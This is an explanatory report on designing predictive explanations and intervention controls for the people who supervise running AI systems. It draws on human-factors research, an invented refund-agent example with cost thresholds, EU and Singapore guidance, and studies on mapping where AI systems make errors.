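# Recourse Interfaces and Predictive Explanations for the Operators of AI Systems

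## What these tools are and what operators need from them

Predictive explanations and recourse interfaces are tools for people who supervise an AI system while it is running. For example, a driver on a motorway may be supervising a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself. Cones close off the lane ahead, but the car holds its speed. It may be about to merge left, or its cameras may have missed the cones, and the driver has perhaps four seconds to decide whether to take the wheel. To choose well, the driver has to know what the car will do next and whether it can handle a closed lane. The driver then needs a wheel and a brake that respond at once. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar car as a test case. Its driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert for the whole trip, and the car cannot check whether the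 driver is alert.

The driver is an operator, meaning a person who supervises or runs an AI system while it is working and can affect what it does. A programmer who watches an AI agent edit a code base is also an operator. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The operator's job is to reduce harm through human oversight, which means monitoring the system and intervening when needed.

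A predictive explanation is information that lets a person foresee what a system will do or whether it will succeed. Examples include a dashboard message that the car will merge in two seconds, and a list of road layouts on which the car tends to fail, which the driver reads before setting off. An account of why the car braked a minute ago counts only if the driver can use it to work out what the car will do at the next junction. A recourse interface is the set of controls through which an operator can stop, correct, take over, undo, escalate or contest what a system does. A receiver-contextualised explanation suits what its receiver already believes, has to decide and has time to read. A driver approaching traffic cones can take in an arrow and perhaps two words, while an engineer who investigates a near miss there a week later will want the log.

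Researchers have not settled on these names, and much of the relevant work uses other terms. Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, write about automation transparency. Roboticists write about legibility, meaning that an onlooker can tell early on what a robot is trying to do. In aviation, operational explainability refers to explanations for the people using a system in service, as opposed to its developers. The controls are called intervention interfaces or intervention options. These terms are only rough equivalents. Automation transparency, for instance, also covers what the system is doing now.

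Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers about eight such terms. They found that researchers often use the terms interchangeably while making different assumptions about users. They also collected questions that users might ask of a system, which are probably a better guide to the literature than the terms. An operator needs to know what the system would do if they took a given action (listed under scrutability), what would happen if conditions changed (intelligibility), and how to correct the system's errors (debuggability).

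### Situation awareness and the need to look ahead

Much of the research on what operators need to know starts from situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988 and developed into a general theory in 1995. Her definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The driver approaching the cones perceives orange shapes and a speed of 110 km/h, comprehends that the lane is closed and the car is still in lane-keeping mode, and projects that the car will reach the cones in four seconds without having merged.

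Predictive explanations serve the projection level. Operators need projection to decide whether to intervene, because that decision depends on what they expect to happen if they don't. A driver who sees the cones and understands that the lane is closed has no reason to grab the wheel if the car is about to merge, and grabbing it might cause an accident. The lower levels matter because a projection based on wrong facts will also be wrong.

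The driver also has to predict both what will happen on the road and what the car will do. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, separates awareness of the task from awareness of the AI system, and lists what an interface should show about the system, including its current mode and goals, its projections of future events, its ability to handle upcoming situations and its projected actions.

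Some experimental evidence supports showing people this forward-looking material. The National Academies report an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people decided whether to use an intelligent agent's recommendations, with displays that covered one, two or all three levels. Adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty information, which is level 3, raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by 14%. Nearly all the benefit of level 3 therefore came from helping people reject bad recommendations, which matters most for oversight. The committee cautions that studies of this kind vary widely in what they display, and that it remains unclear which items are worth showing in real time.

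### Live information and explanation after the fact

Most work on explainable AI explains what a system has already done. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the logic behind a past action or recommendation. Endsley makes the same distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, describing useful transparency as current and prospective and explainable AI as primarily retrospective.

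She favors live information under time pressure for two reasons. Explanations take time to read, and an operator who has to examine the factors behind each action soon has more to read than time allows. The systems also change, so what an operator learned in training about a model's behavior may be out of date after an update, whereas a live display can reflect what the system can do now. On this view, explanations are still useful, but more slowly, because they improve the operator's mental model (the working idea of how the system behaves) for the next occasion.

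The National Academies cite Miller (2021) for the opposite view, that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system's performance live, so they must get the information beforehand in training and briefings, or afterwards in debriefings. Both sides agree that operators have little attention to spare, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a display quick enough to read during an operation. The committee leaves that question to be settled separately for each class of operation.

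The dispute affects where to put a predictive explanation more than whether to have one. An explanation's subject doesn't depend on when the operator reads it. For example, the list of difficult road layouts is about the future even though the driver reads it at home. When there is time to review a recommendation before acting on it, the committee expects explanations to directly inform the decision too.

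### Knowing enough and being able to act

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do.
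- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

They claim that the four are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Predictive explanations supply part of epistemic access, and recourse interfaces supply causal power.

Suppose the operator of a factory robot sees on a display that the arm is about to hit a colleague and presses the stop button, but the button is broken. The colleague is hurt even though the forecast was correct. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, and they put any workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default in the same class.

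Failures are harder to notice when an operator has power over a system but does not know why it produces its results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer whose software scores video interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, then automatically lists the successful candidates. The employer sets the pass mark, so has some power over the result, but receives no explanation of the scores. If the software fails a good candidate for a flat voice, that candidate is left off the list, and the employer cannot tell that they should be called back.

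The two conditions also interact. Time pressure can weaken both, because an operator with a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand it, and an override available for only a split second may expire before anyone can use it. A control that slows the system down can also improve the operator's knowledge by giving them more time to look. An interface designer has less influence over the other two conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats stimulating work and autonomy as things the job itself has to provide.

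This conceptual analysis is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that differs between a factory and an admissions office. A little evidence suggests that the conditions match how people experience the role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice. These self-reports do not show who would have prevented more crashes.

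According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. An organisation that does not give an operator usable information and working controls therefore has poor grounds for blaming that operator afterwards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about this arrangement in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and everyone else wrongly believes that humans are in control.

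### Bainbridge's ironies

Better automation can make these conditions harder to meet, as Bainbridge (1983) argued about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to specify. One of these is taking over from the machine, usually when something has already gone wrong and more skill than average is needed. Months of watching the machine run smoothly give the operator no practice at this, so Bainbridge writes that even a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced.

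Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel and must act on minimal information. Constant monitoring does not solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve it either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

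The operator also has trouble checking the machine's decisions. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it isn't clear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an impossible task. Her remedies include regular hands-on practice or simulator time, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. For failures that unfold within a few seconds she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The driver with four seconds at the cones is close to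 this case.

Endsley judges that the argument still holds after forty years, and that AI adds to it because its workings are opaque and can change. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. People also judge their own awareness poorly. Across 37 studies, how aware they felt correlated very weakly with objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Tool builders therefore can't rely on operators to notice that they have lost track of what the system is doing and look for information.

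### Recourse for the operator and recourse for the person affected

Readers from machine learning may confuse recourse in this report with algorithmic recourse, which concerns the person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change to get a different answer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) lists a system's operators and the people whose cases it decides as separate audiences for explanations.

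They also act in different ways. In the hiring example, a rejected candidate might retake the interview or file a complaint, while an operator might suspend the scoring, restore people to the list or send a doubtful batch to a human reviewer. The candidate acts on one case, usually after the decision, and the operator acts on a running system that may be deciding hundreds. A company can therefore have a good appeals process for applicants but give its own staff no way to halt the software.

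### How the subject developed

Research on AI explanations and research on human factors ran in parallel for decades. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained their conclusions by printing the chain of rules behind them. The National Academies credit these traces with improving trust and insight, but note that they rested on a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation for people. Bainbridge, Endsley and others in human factors worked on cockpits and control rooms, where the practical concern was whether someone could intervene.

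By 2017 the two had begun to meet in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, lists these topics under monitoring:

- transparency of models whose workings people can inspect
- interpretability of black-box models
- adversarial transparency, meaning the security problems that openness can create
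- visualisation and situational awareness
- detailed audit trails, on the pattern of an aircraft's black box
- report sufficiency, or how much to report so that a person is informed but not overwhelmed
- causal accounting, which separates causes from mere correlations in automated reports

Several of the entries anticipate predictive explanation. Mallah mentions listing an agent's most likely next actions and summarising its possible future states, and wants situational awareness to include the main reasons for upcoming decisions. Under report sufficiency, he suggests that a system report more when risk or uncertainty rises. However, the document covers the operator's controls, including interruption and the transfer of control, outside the monitoring entries. It treats interruption mainly as a property of the agent, which should accept a shutdown command, with little on how a person would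 find and use the control in time. More recently, Gaube and colleagues include both monitoring and intervening in their definition of oversight, and make the capacity to intervene depend on both understanding and control.

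## Set down what the operator must foresee and decide

The builder of a forecast or a control has to know which decision it is for. The driver approaching the cones had one decision to make, whether to take the wheel, and that settled what belonged on the dashboard. Most operators make several decisions, at different speeds and with different powers, so the specification for a tool starts with a list of them. Beside each decision the builder writes down:

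- the question the operator has to answer about the system
- the time between the first sign of trouble and the point where acting no longer helps
- the cost of acting when the system was right
- the cost of not acting when the system was wrong
- the operator's authority, meaning what they may do without asking anyone

### A refund agent as an example

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to settle 1,000 refund claims a day. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's message, the order record and any photographs, compares them with the shop's refund rules, and approves or refuses a payment. It settles 20 of these claims wrongly, and to keep the sums simple, all 20 are payments that the shop does not owe. The agent works from 8:00 to 18:00, at 100 claims an hour, and the bank sends out the day's payments at 18:00.

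One operator supervises the agent. A proper check takes seven minutes, so the operator can examine 60 claims in a seven-hour day. A wrong payment costs the shop €60 on average, and holding a correct payment until the next day costs about €6 in complaints and staff time. The operator's decisions then look like this:

| Decision | Question | Time available | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of not acting | Authority |
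|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 60 claims to examine | Which approved payments are likeliest to be wrong? | Until 18:00 | Seven minutes lost on a sound claim | €60 for each wrong payment that goes out | Operator |
| Hold or release an examined payment | Does the shop owe this money? | Seven minutes, before 18:00 | €6 | €60 | Operator |
| Pause the agent | Will the next claims go wrong too? | About half an hour | €600 for each hour of claims that moves to the next day | 50 more doubtful claims every half hour | Operator for one hour, then the head of customer service |
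| Report a pattern to the engineers | Do the errors share a cause? | End of the day | An engineer's wasted morning | The same errors tomorrow | Operator reports, engineers change the agent |

The half hour for a pause is a judgement about workload. If the agent starts to misread a whole class of claims, the operator can still hold the payments before 18:00, but 50 doubtful claims take almost six hours to check.

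The costs also determine how sure the operator must be before acting. Suppose a payment has probability p of being wrong, a wrong payment loses L, and holding a correct one costs c. On average, releasing the payment costs pL and holding it costs (1 − p)c. Holding is cheaper when p exceeds c/(L + c), which here is 6/66, or about 9%. The same threshold applies to a pause, with p as the share of coming claims that will go wrong.

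An average payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, so an operator who knows nothing else about it should let it through. The display has to pick out the payments with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. The operator should hold a payment whether that chance is 40% or 60%, so the builder can put less effort into telling those apart. A hospital will find it harder than a shop does to put a figure on the harm from each kind of error, but even a rough ratio between the two shows whether the operator should step in on slight suspicion or wait for strong evidence.

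### The people and layers around the operator

The operator's list leaves out decisions that belong to other people. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, along with their own goals, technology and rules.

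Oversight can happen at different speeds. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses results from many cases to retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In one example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a governance committee can restrict the software to certain patient groups. The radiologist needs the scan and the committee needs error rates by group, so a single dashboard would probably serve one of them badly. One person may hold several of these oversight roles.

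Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template, with entries for each layer and for a process of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For the refund agent's real-time oversight, it might read:

| Template entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay the refunds the shop owes on the same day. Main risk: paying money it does not owe |
| AI system | Approves or refuses claims without human approval. Known limits: none recorded yet |
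| People in the task | Customers, who submit claims and can complain |
| Organisation | The shop's refund rules and the 18:00 payment run |
| Oversight task | Stop wrong payments without delaying many correct ones |
| Oversight technology | A queue of approved payments, with controls to hold a payment and pause the agent |
| Oversight personnel | One trained operator |
| Oversight organisation | The operator answers to the head of customer service and reports patterns to the engineers |
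| Monitor | New payments throughout the day |
| Assess risk | Compare each payment's chance of being wrong with the 9% threshold |
| Decide | The four decisions in the operator's list, with a recorded reason for every hold |
| Intervene | Hold, release, pause or report |

An engineer who checks error rates each week would fill in a second copy for systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who reads complaints would fill in a third. The empty entry for known limits is also useful because it shows that nobody has yet worked out where the agent tends to fail.

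The template has no separate entry for the time available or the consequences of a mistaken intervention, although Gaube and colleagues discuss effort, delay and risk elsewhere in the framework. This omission matters in their completed hiring example, where the entry for decision protocols is an instruction for all overseers to rely on their training, duties and discretion. A designer could not work out from that when a hiring manager should ignore the AI's score, or which warning should prompt the manager to do so. The list of decisions under "Decide" fills this gap.

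Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers shared responsibility in a way that could leave each waiting for the other. Members of the research team filled in the examples themselves, so the exercise is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but it doesn't show whether operators working under a completed template prevent more harm.

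### How the aim changes the display

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: handover, error detection and synergy. A builder has to know which one the organisation wants, because each requires different information.

In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Suppose a customer claims to have returned two parcels but the warehouse has logged only one, and the agent stops because its rules don't cover the case. The operator needs to see why the agent stopped, what it has already done and what is left to do. The other 999 claims are irrelevant to resolving this one. But a display of only this information would show none of the 20 wrong payments, because the agent settled those without stopping.

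To detect errors, the operator has to find failures the system has not reported. The display has to direct attention to suspicious payments and show evidence the operator can check independently. If it shows only the agent's summary of a photograph, the operator cannot tell that the agent misread the photograph.

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring can succeed only if the information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A warehouse record of a missing parcel therefore has to reach the refund operator before 18:00 and stand out in the queue. The operator also has to know whether a missing entry means the parcel never arrived or the warehouse is a day behind with its records.

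Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, the operator has to catch wrong outputs without rejecting correct ones. Suppose the refund operator examines 60 payments at random, which on average include 1.2 wrong payments and 58.8 correct ones. If the operator catches every wrong payment among them but also refuses one in 20 of the correct ones, the review removes 1.2 errors and adds about 2.9. The shop would end the day with almost 22 errors instead of 20.

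A display meant to achieve synergy therefore has to show operators where the agent is more reliable than they are and how their past interventions turned out. The shop also needs to measure how well the agent and the operator each perform alone. For the refund agent, error detection is a reasonable first aim, provided that the shop also counts mistaken refusals.

### What people do when nobody names the decision

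People given a general duty to check a system may fall back on the job they already know. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology, all of whom had graded tests before. They had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had correctly graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient. One participant knew the job was oversight but said the formatting of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

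The groups then looked for smaller sets of answers to check, and their choices depended on what they wanted to prevent. To find unearned points, they considered checking extreme cases, such as answers with full marks. To stop students from failing unfairly, one group proposed looking for cases where the AI had given too few points. These goals require sorting the answers differently, so the organisation has to choose one or divide the checking time between them. Some participants also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun, and checkers might do this if the organisation leaves the choice entirely to them.

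The researchers drew four user requirements from the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other overseers and with the AI. The researchers combined these requirements with a theory of work design to produce twelve design considerations, such as giving feedback on the effects of an intervention and keeping the workload manageable.

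The paper prototypes show how a control can change the overseer's job. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. One of those groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants removed direct corrections, so the overseer could only ask the AI to grade again.

An accept button beside each of the refund operator's 1,000 payments would suggest that all of them need a verdict. A short queue with a "hold" button would fit the job better. Removing the hold button to clarify the operator's role would be a mistake because, unlike the graders, the operator has a deadline and needs a sure way to stop a payment before 18:00.

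These workshops are good evidence that capable people can misread a vague oversight duty, but weak evidence about which interface works, because the participants drew their designs on paper and nobody measured whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors.

### What law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for the purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and exam grading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the Act's Article 13 as a general mandate for transparency and interpretability. In practice, the organisation using a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

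Article 14, which covers human oversight, requires a provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and "duly monitor its operation", according to an excerpt reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also lists correct interpretation of outputs among the key requirements. As the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes, overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

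Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Both articles are in those sections.

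The Omnibus also softened a duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. Tool builders therefore have even less reason to assume that every operator is well trained.

Article 14 lists abilities but leaves the decisions open. A provider could supply a stop button and a page of known limitations without anyone deciding which event should make the overseer press the button, or how quickly. The Act requires what is "appropriate and proportionate", but sets no general figure for response time, workload or the share of errors that overseers must catch. Technical standards are supposed to help providers comply, but they are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the changes. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, though its builder could still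 use Article 14 as a checklist.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers operational explainability, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The developer still has to work out what detail and timing are appropriate for each user and decision.

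The air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues shows why a single figure for timing would not work. Some of the AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which leaves time to study a forecast of congestion. A collision warning may need a response much sooner, and the controller cannot pause the task because aircraft cannot stop in flight. EASA's description also concerns how a result came about, so a developer could satisfy it without showing the controller what the system will do next.

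Singapore's guidance comes closer to naming decisions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to define points where an agent needs human approval. It suggests four triggers:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making payments
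- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

If the trigger for irreversible actions were applied literally, every payment would go to the refund operator, who can examine only 60. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. Elsewhere, it gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a preset amount, which it leaves the organisation to choose.

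The shop can derive a limit from its own costs. If 2% of payments go wrong, whatever their size, holding a payment is cheaper than releasing it unexamined when 0.02 times the amount exceeds 0.98 times €6, which is the case for any payment above €294. If more than 60 payments a day exceed that amount, the shop needs another operator, a higher limit or a better way to pick out doubtful payments.

IMDA also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. It does not say what counts as low. A perfect reviewer of randomly chosen refunds would change only 2% of them, so an auditor needs to know the agent's error rate before judging the reviewer.

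IMDA also recommends denying an action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable. The refund shop instead sends out unexamined payments at 18:00. That may be acceptable for a €20 payment, but the specification should state the default for each kind of payment so that someone has to defend it.

### Signs of a bad specification

Some faults are visible on paper, before anyone builds a display:

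- The specification contains a duty to monitor but no decision. "Monitor the agent for anomalies" does not settle what the operator should do after finding one, so the designer cannot tell what to show.
- The work does not fit into the day. "Review all refunds" means 1,000 checks of seven minutes each, or about 117 hours.
- Information arrives too late to use. A list of suspicious payments at 19:00 is no help if the bank sent the money an hour earlier.
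- The person with authority is absent. If only the head of customer service may pause the agent, and that person works Monday to Friday, nobody can pause it on a Saturday.
- Only one kind of mistake counts. An operator who holds every payment looks perfect if the shop counts only wrong payments, and one who releases everything looks perfect if it counts only delays. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.
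- Two people have the same duty and neither has to act first.
- The display includes a number that no decision depends on. If a confidence score appears beside every refund but nobody can say which score should lead to a hold, the operator will have to invent a rule or ignore the score.

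## Map the system's abilities and limits before it is used

The refund shop's template still reads "none recorded yet" beside the agent's known limits. The operator can check only 60 of the day's 1,000 claims, so the builder needs to find out which claims the agent tends to get wrong and teach this to the operator before the first shift. The builder can do this in at least four ways: measure error rates for each type of case, score the agent's abilities against the demands of the work, show operators how the agent behaves when its choices matter most, or train them with rules about when to rely on it.

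### What makes a limit easy to learn

Researchers call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed experimentally that the shape of this boundary affects both what people learn about a system and how well they perform with it. One factor is parsimony, or how simple the boundary is to describe. "The agent fails when an order comes back in two parcels" is simple. Another is stochasticity, or inconsistency. If the agent fails on only half of these cases and nothing visible separates them from the other half, the operator learns very little from each failure. A third factor is the task's dimensionality, or how many features each case has. The more features there are, the more possible explanations there are for an error.

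People work most easily with a system whose errors are consistent and simple to describe. A shop choosing between two agents may therefore do better with the slightly less accurate one if its errors are all in one kind of task. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely compared different patterns of error, so it is hard to say how much accuracy to give up for a simpler pattern.

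### Error rates by type of case

The most direct method is to run the agent on past claims for which the shop knows the right outcome, sort the claims into types and count the errors. The claims should not come from the agent's training data, which would make it look better than it is. Suppose a day's worth of claims gives this result:

| Type of claim | Claims | Wrong payments | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
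| Order returned in two parcels | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Claim supported by a photograph | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| All others | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

Only the two-parcel claims are above the 9% threshold for holding a payment. An operator who checks all 50 of them and catches every error stops eight wrong payments, compared with 1.2 from 60 random checks.

With only eight errors, though, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 8% to 29%, so the true rate could still be below the threshold. If the builder tested 200 two-parcel claims and found 32 errors, the interval would narrow to between 12% and 22%. A builder who tests dozens of categories will also find some that look bad by chance, and should use new claims to retest any that look bad.

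Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call a short statement of such a result a behaviour description. It describes what the system tends to get wrong, but not why. They recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple, and limited to common or serious errors. One for the refund operator might read: "When an order comes back in two parcels, the agent wrongly approves about one claim in six. Check the warehouse record for both parcels."

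Researchers tested descriptions of an AI's behaviour with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answers, and one saw the answers with the descriptions. Everyone labelled 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five items of one type and one of five of another. The descriptions appeared beside items of these two types and gave the AI's accuracy on that type.

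People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, at 95% confidence) and on the birds (by 0 to 16). The descriptions made no difference on the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. But descriptions didn't significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks, so the study is weaker evidence for the descriptions themselves than for combining them with the AI's answers. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that harm.

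In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever they read that it was 20% accurate would have been right four times out of five. Participants apparently did not do this, which is a good reason to put the recommended action in the description.

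A known weakness can be hard to repair. Cabrera and colleagues say that retraining a model to fix one problem can create others and may need data that is expensive or hard to find. Until the weakness is repaired, the shop could program the agent to send every two-parcel claim to the operator, so that the operator wouldn't have to remember the weakness.

### Ability profiles

Error rates give no guidance about types of claim that the shop has never tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method for predicting success on unfamiliar tasks, called ADeLe. The journal Nature published it in 2026. It places tasks and systems on the same scales:

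1. A language model reads each test question and scores its demands on 18 scales, using written rubrics. The scales run from 0 to "5 or above" and include logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences.
2. The system under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the success rate against the level of demand. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
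4. A small statistical model learns to predict success on a new question from its demand scores.

In a simple version with one scale, the chance that a system with ability a succeeds at a task with demand d follows a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). A system with ability 3 has a 73% chance of success at demand 2, a 50% chance at demand 3 and a 27% chance at demand 4.

Real curves differ in steepness. If this one were twice as steep, the chances of success at demands 2 and 4 would be 88% and 12%. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and much flatter ones for social-science knowledge, where the score separates successes from failures less well. Tasks also make several demands at once. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is only 2 and the task demands 4.

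One scale, volume, covers tasks that are hard only because they are long. If a system gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The agent could fail on a refund claim for ten items in the same way, even though each item is simple.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. ADeLe scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. They also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the questions, and it scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69 on the same three tests. The scales are therefore most useful on unfamiliar work, although the forecasts are also least reliable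 there. For o1, an OpenAI reasoning model and the strongest system in the study, ADeLe scored 0.71 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published work, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate. The AUROC scores for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87, so the summary may be loosely calling AUROC "accuracy". A builder therefore can't safely assume that 88 of every 100 forecasts will be right.

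The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the published profiles, version 1.0, date from March 2025 and that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The test set has few questions at the highest level and little that resembles an agent's work, so a builder would need to add harder and more realistic tasks. The OECD's capability scales are simpler to apply, but experts assign the levels by judgement instead of calculating them from test results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what a system can do to what it tends to do (its propensities).

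Zhou and colleagues did not test whether operators catch more errors with these profiles. An operator with seven minutes per claim is unlikely to study 18 scores, but the builder can use them to decide which new types of claim belong in the operator's queue.

### Showing an agent's most consequential moments

A driver who watches an hour of uneventful motorway driving will learn little about how the car handles a closed lane. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents an algorithm that picks out more useful clips. It uses Q-values, the agent's estimates of the future reward from each action it could take, and calculates a situation's importance as the highest Q-value minus the lowest. On an empty road, the car's options might have values of 10, 9 and 9, which gives an importance of 1. At a closed lane, merging might be worth 10, braking 8 and holding speed −90, which gives 100. In the paper's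 experiment, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each. A variant also avoids clips that resemble each other.

Participants watched summaries of several Pac-Man players and chose one to play for them. They picked the better player significantly more often after watching these clips than after watching random clips or the first clips from a game, and the variant improved their choices further. But choosing an agent is easier than supervising one, because a supervisor must also know when to step in.

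Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) studied a problem closer to supervision in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a situation critical if the best action is much better than the average one. At the cones, the average action is worth −24, which is 34 less than the best. This measure can differ from Amir and Amir's. If 19 steering options are worth 10 and one is worth −90, Amir and Amir's measure is 100, but the gap between the best and the average is only 5.

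In the main study, 60 participants compared two simulated driving agents. One had trained for longer and handled some traffic situations that the other could not. Participants saw either ten critical states for each agent, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new traffic situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), and the other two groups showed no such difference. But people who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control overall, even from the worse agent. The study did not test whether participants could take over in time, because they only rated what they would do.

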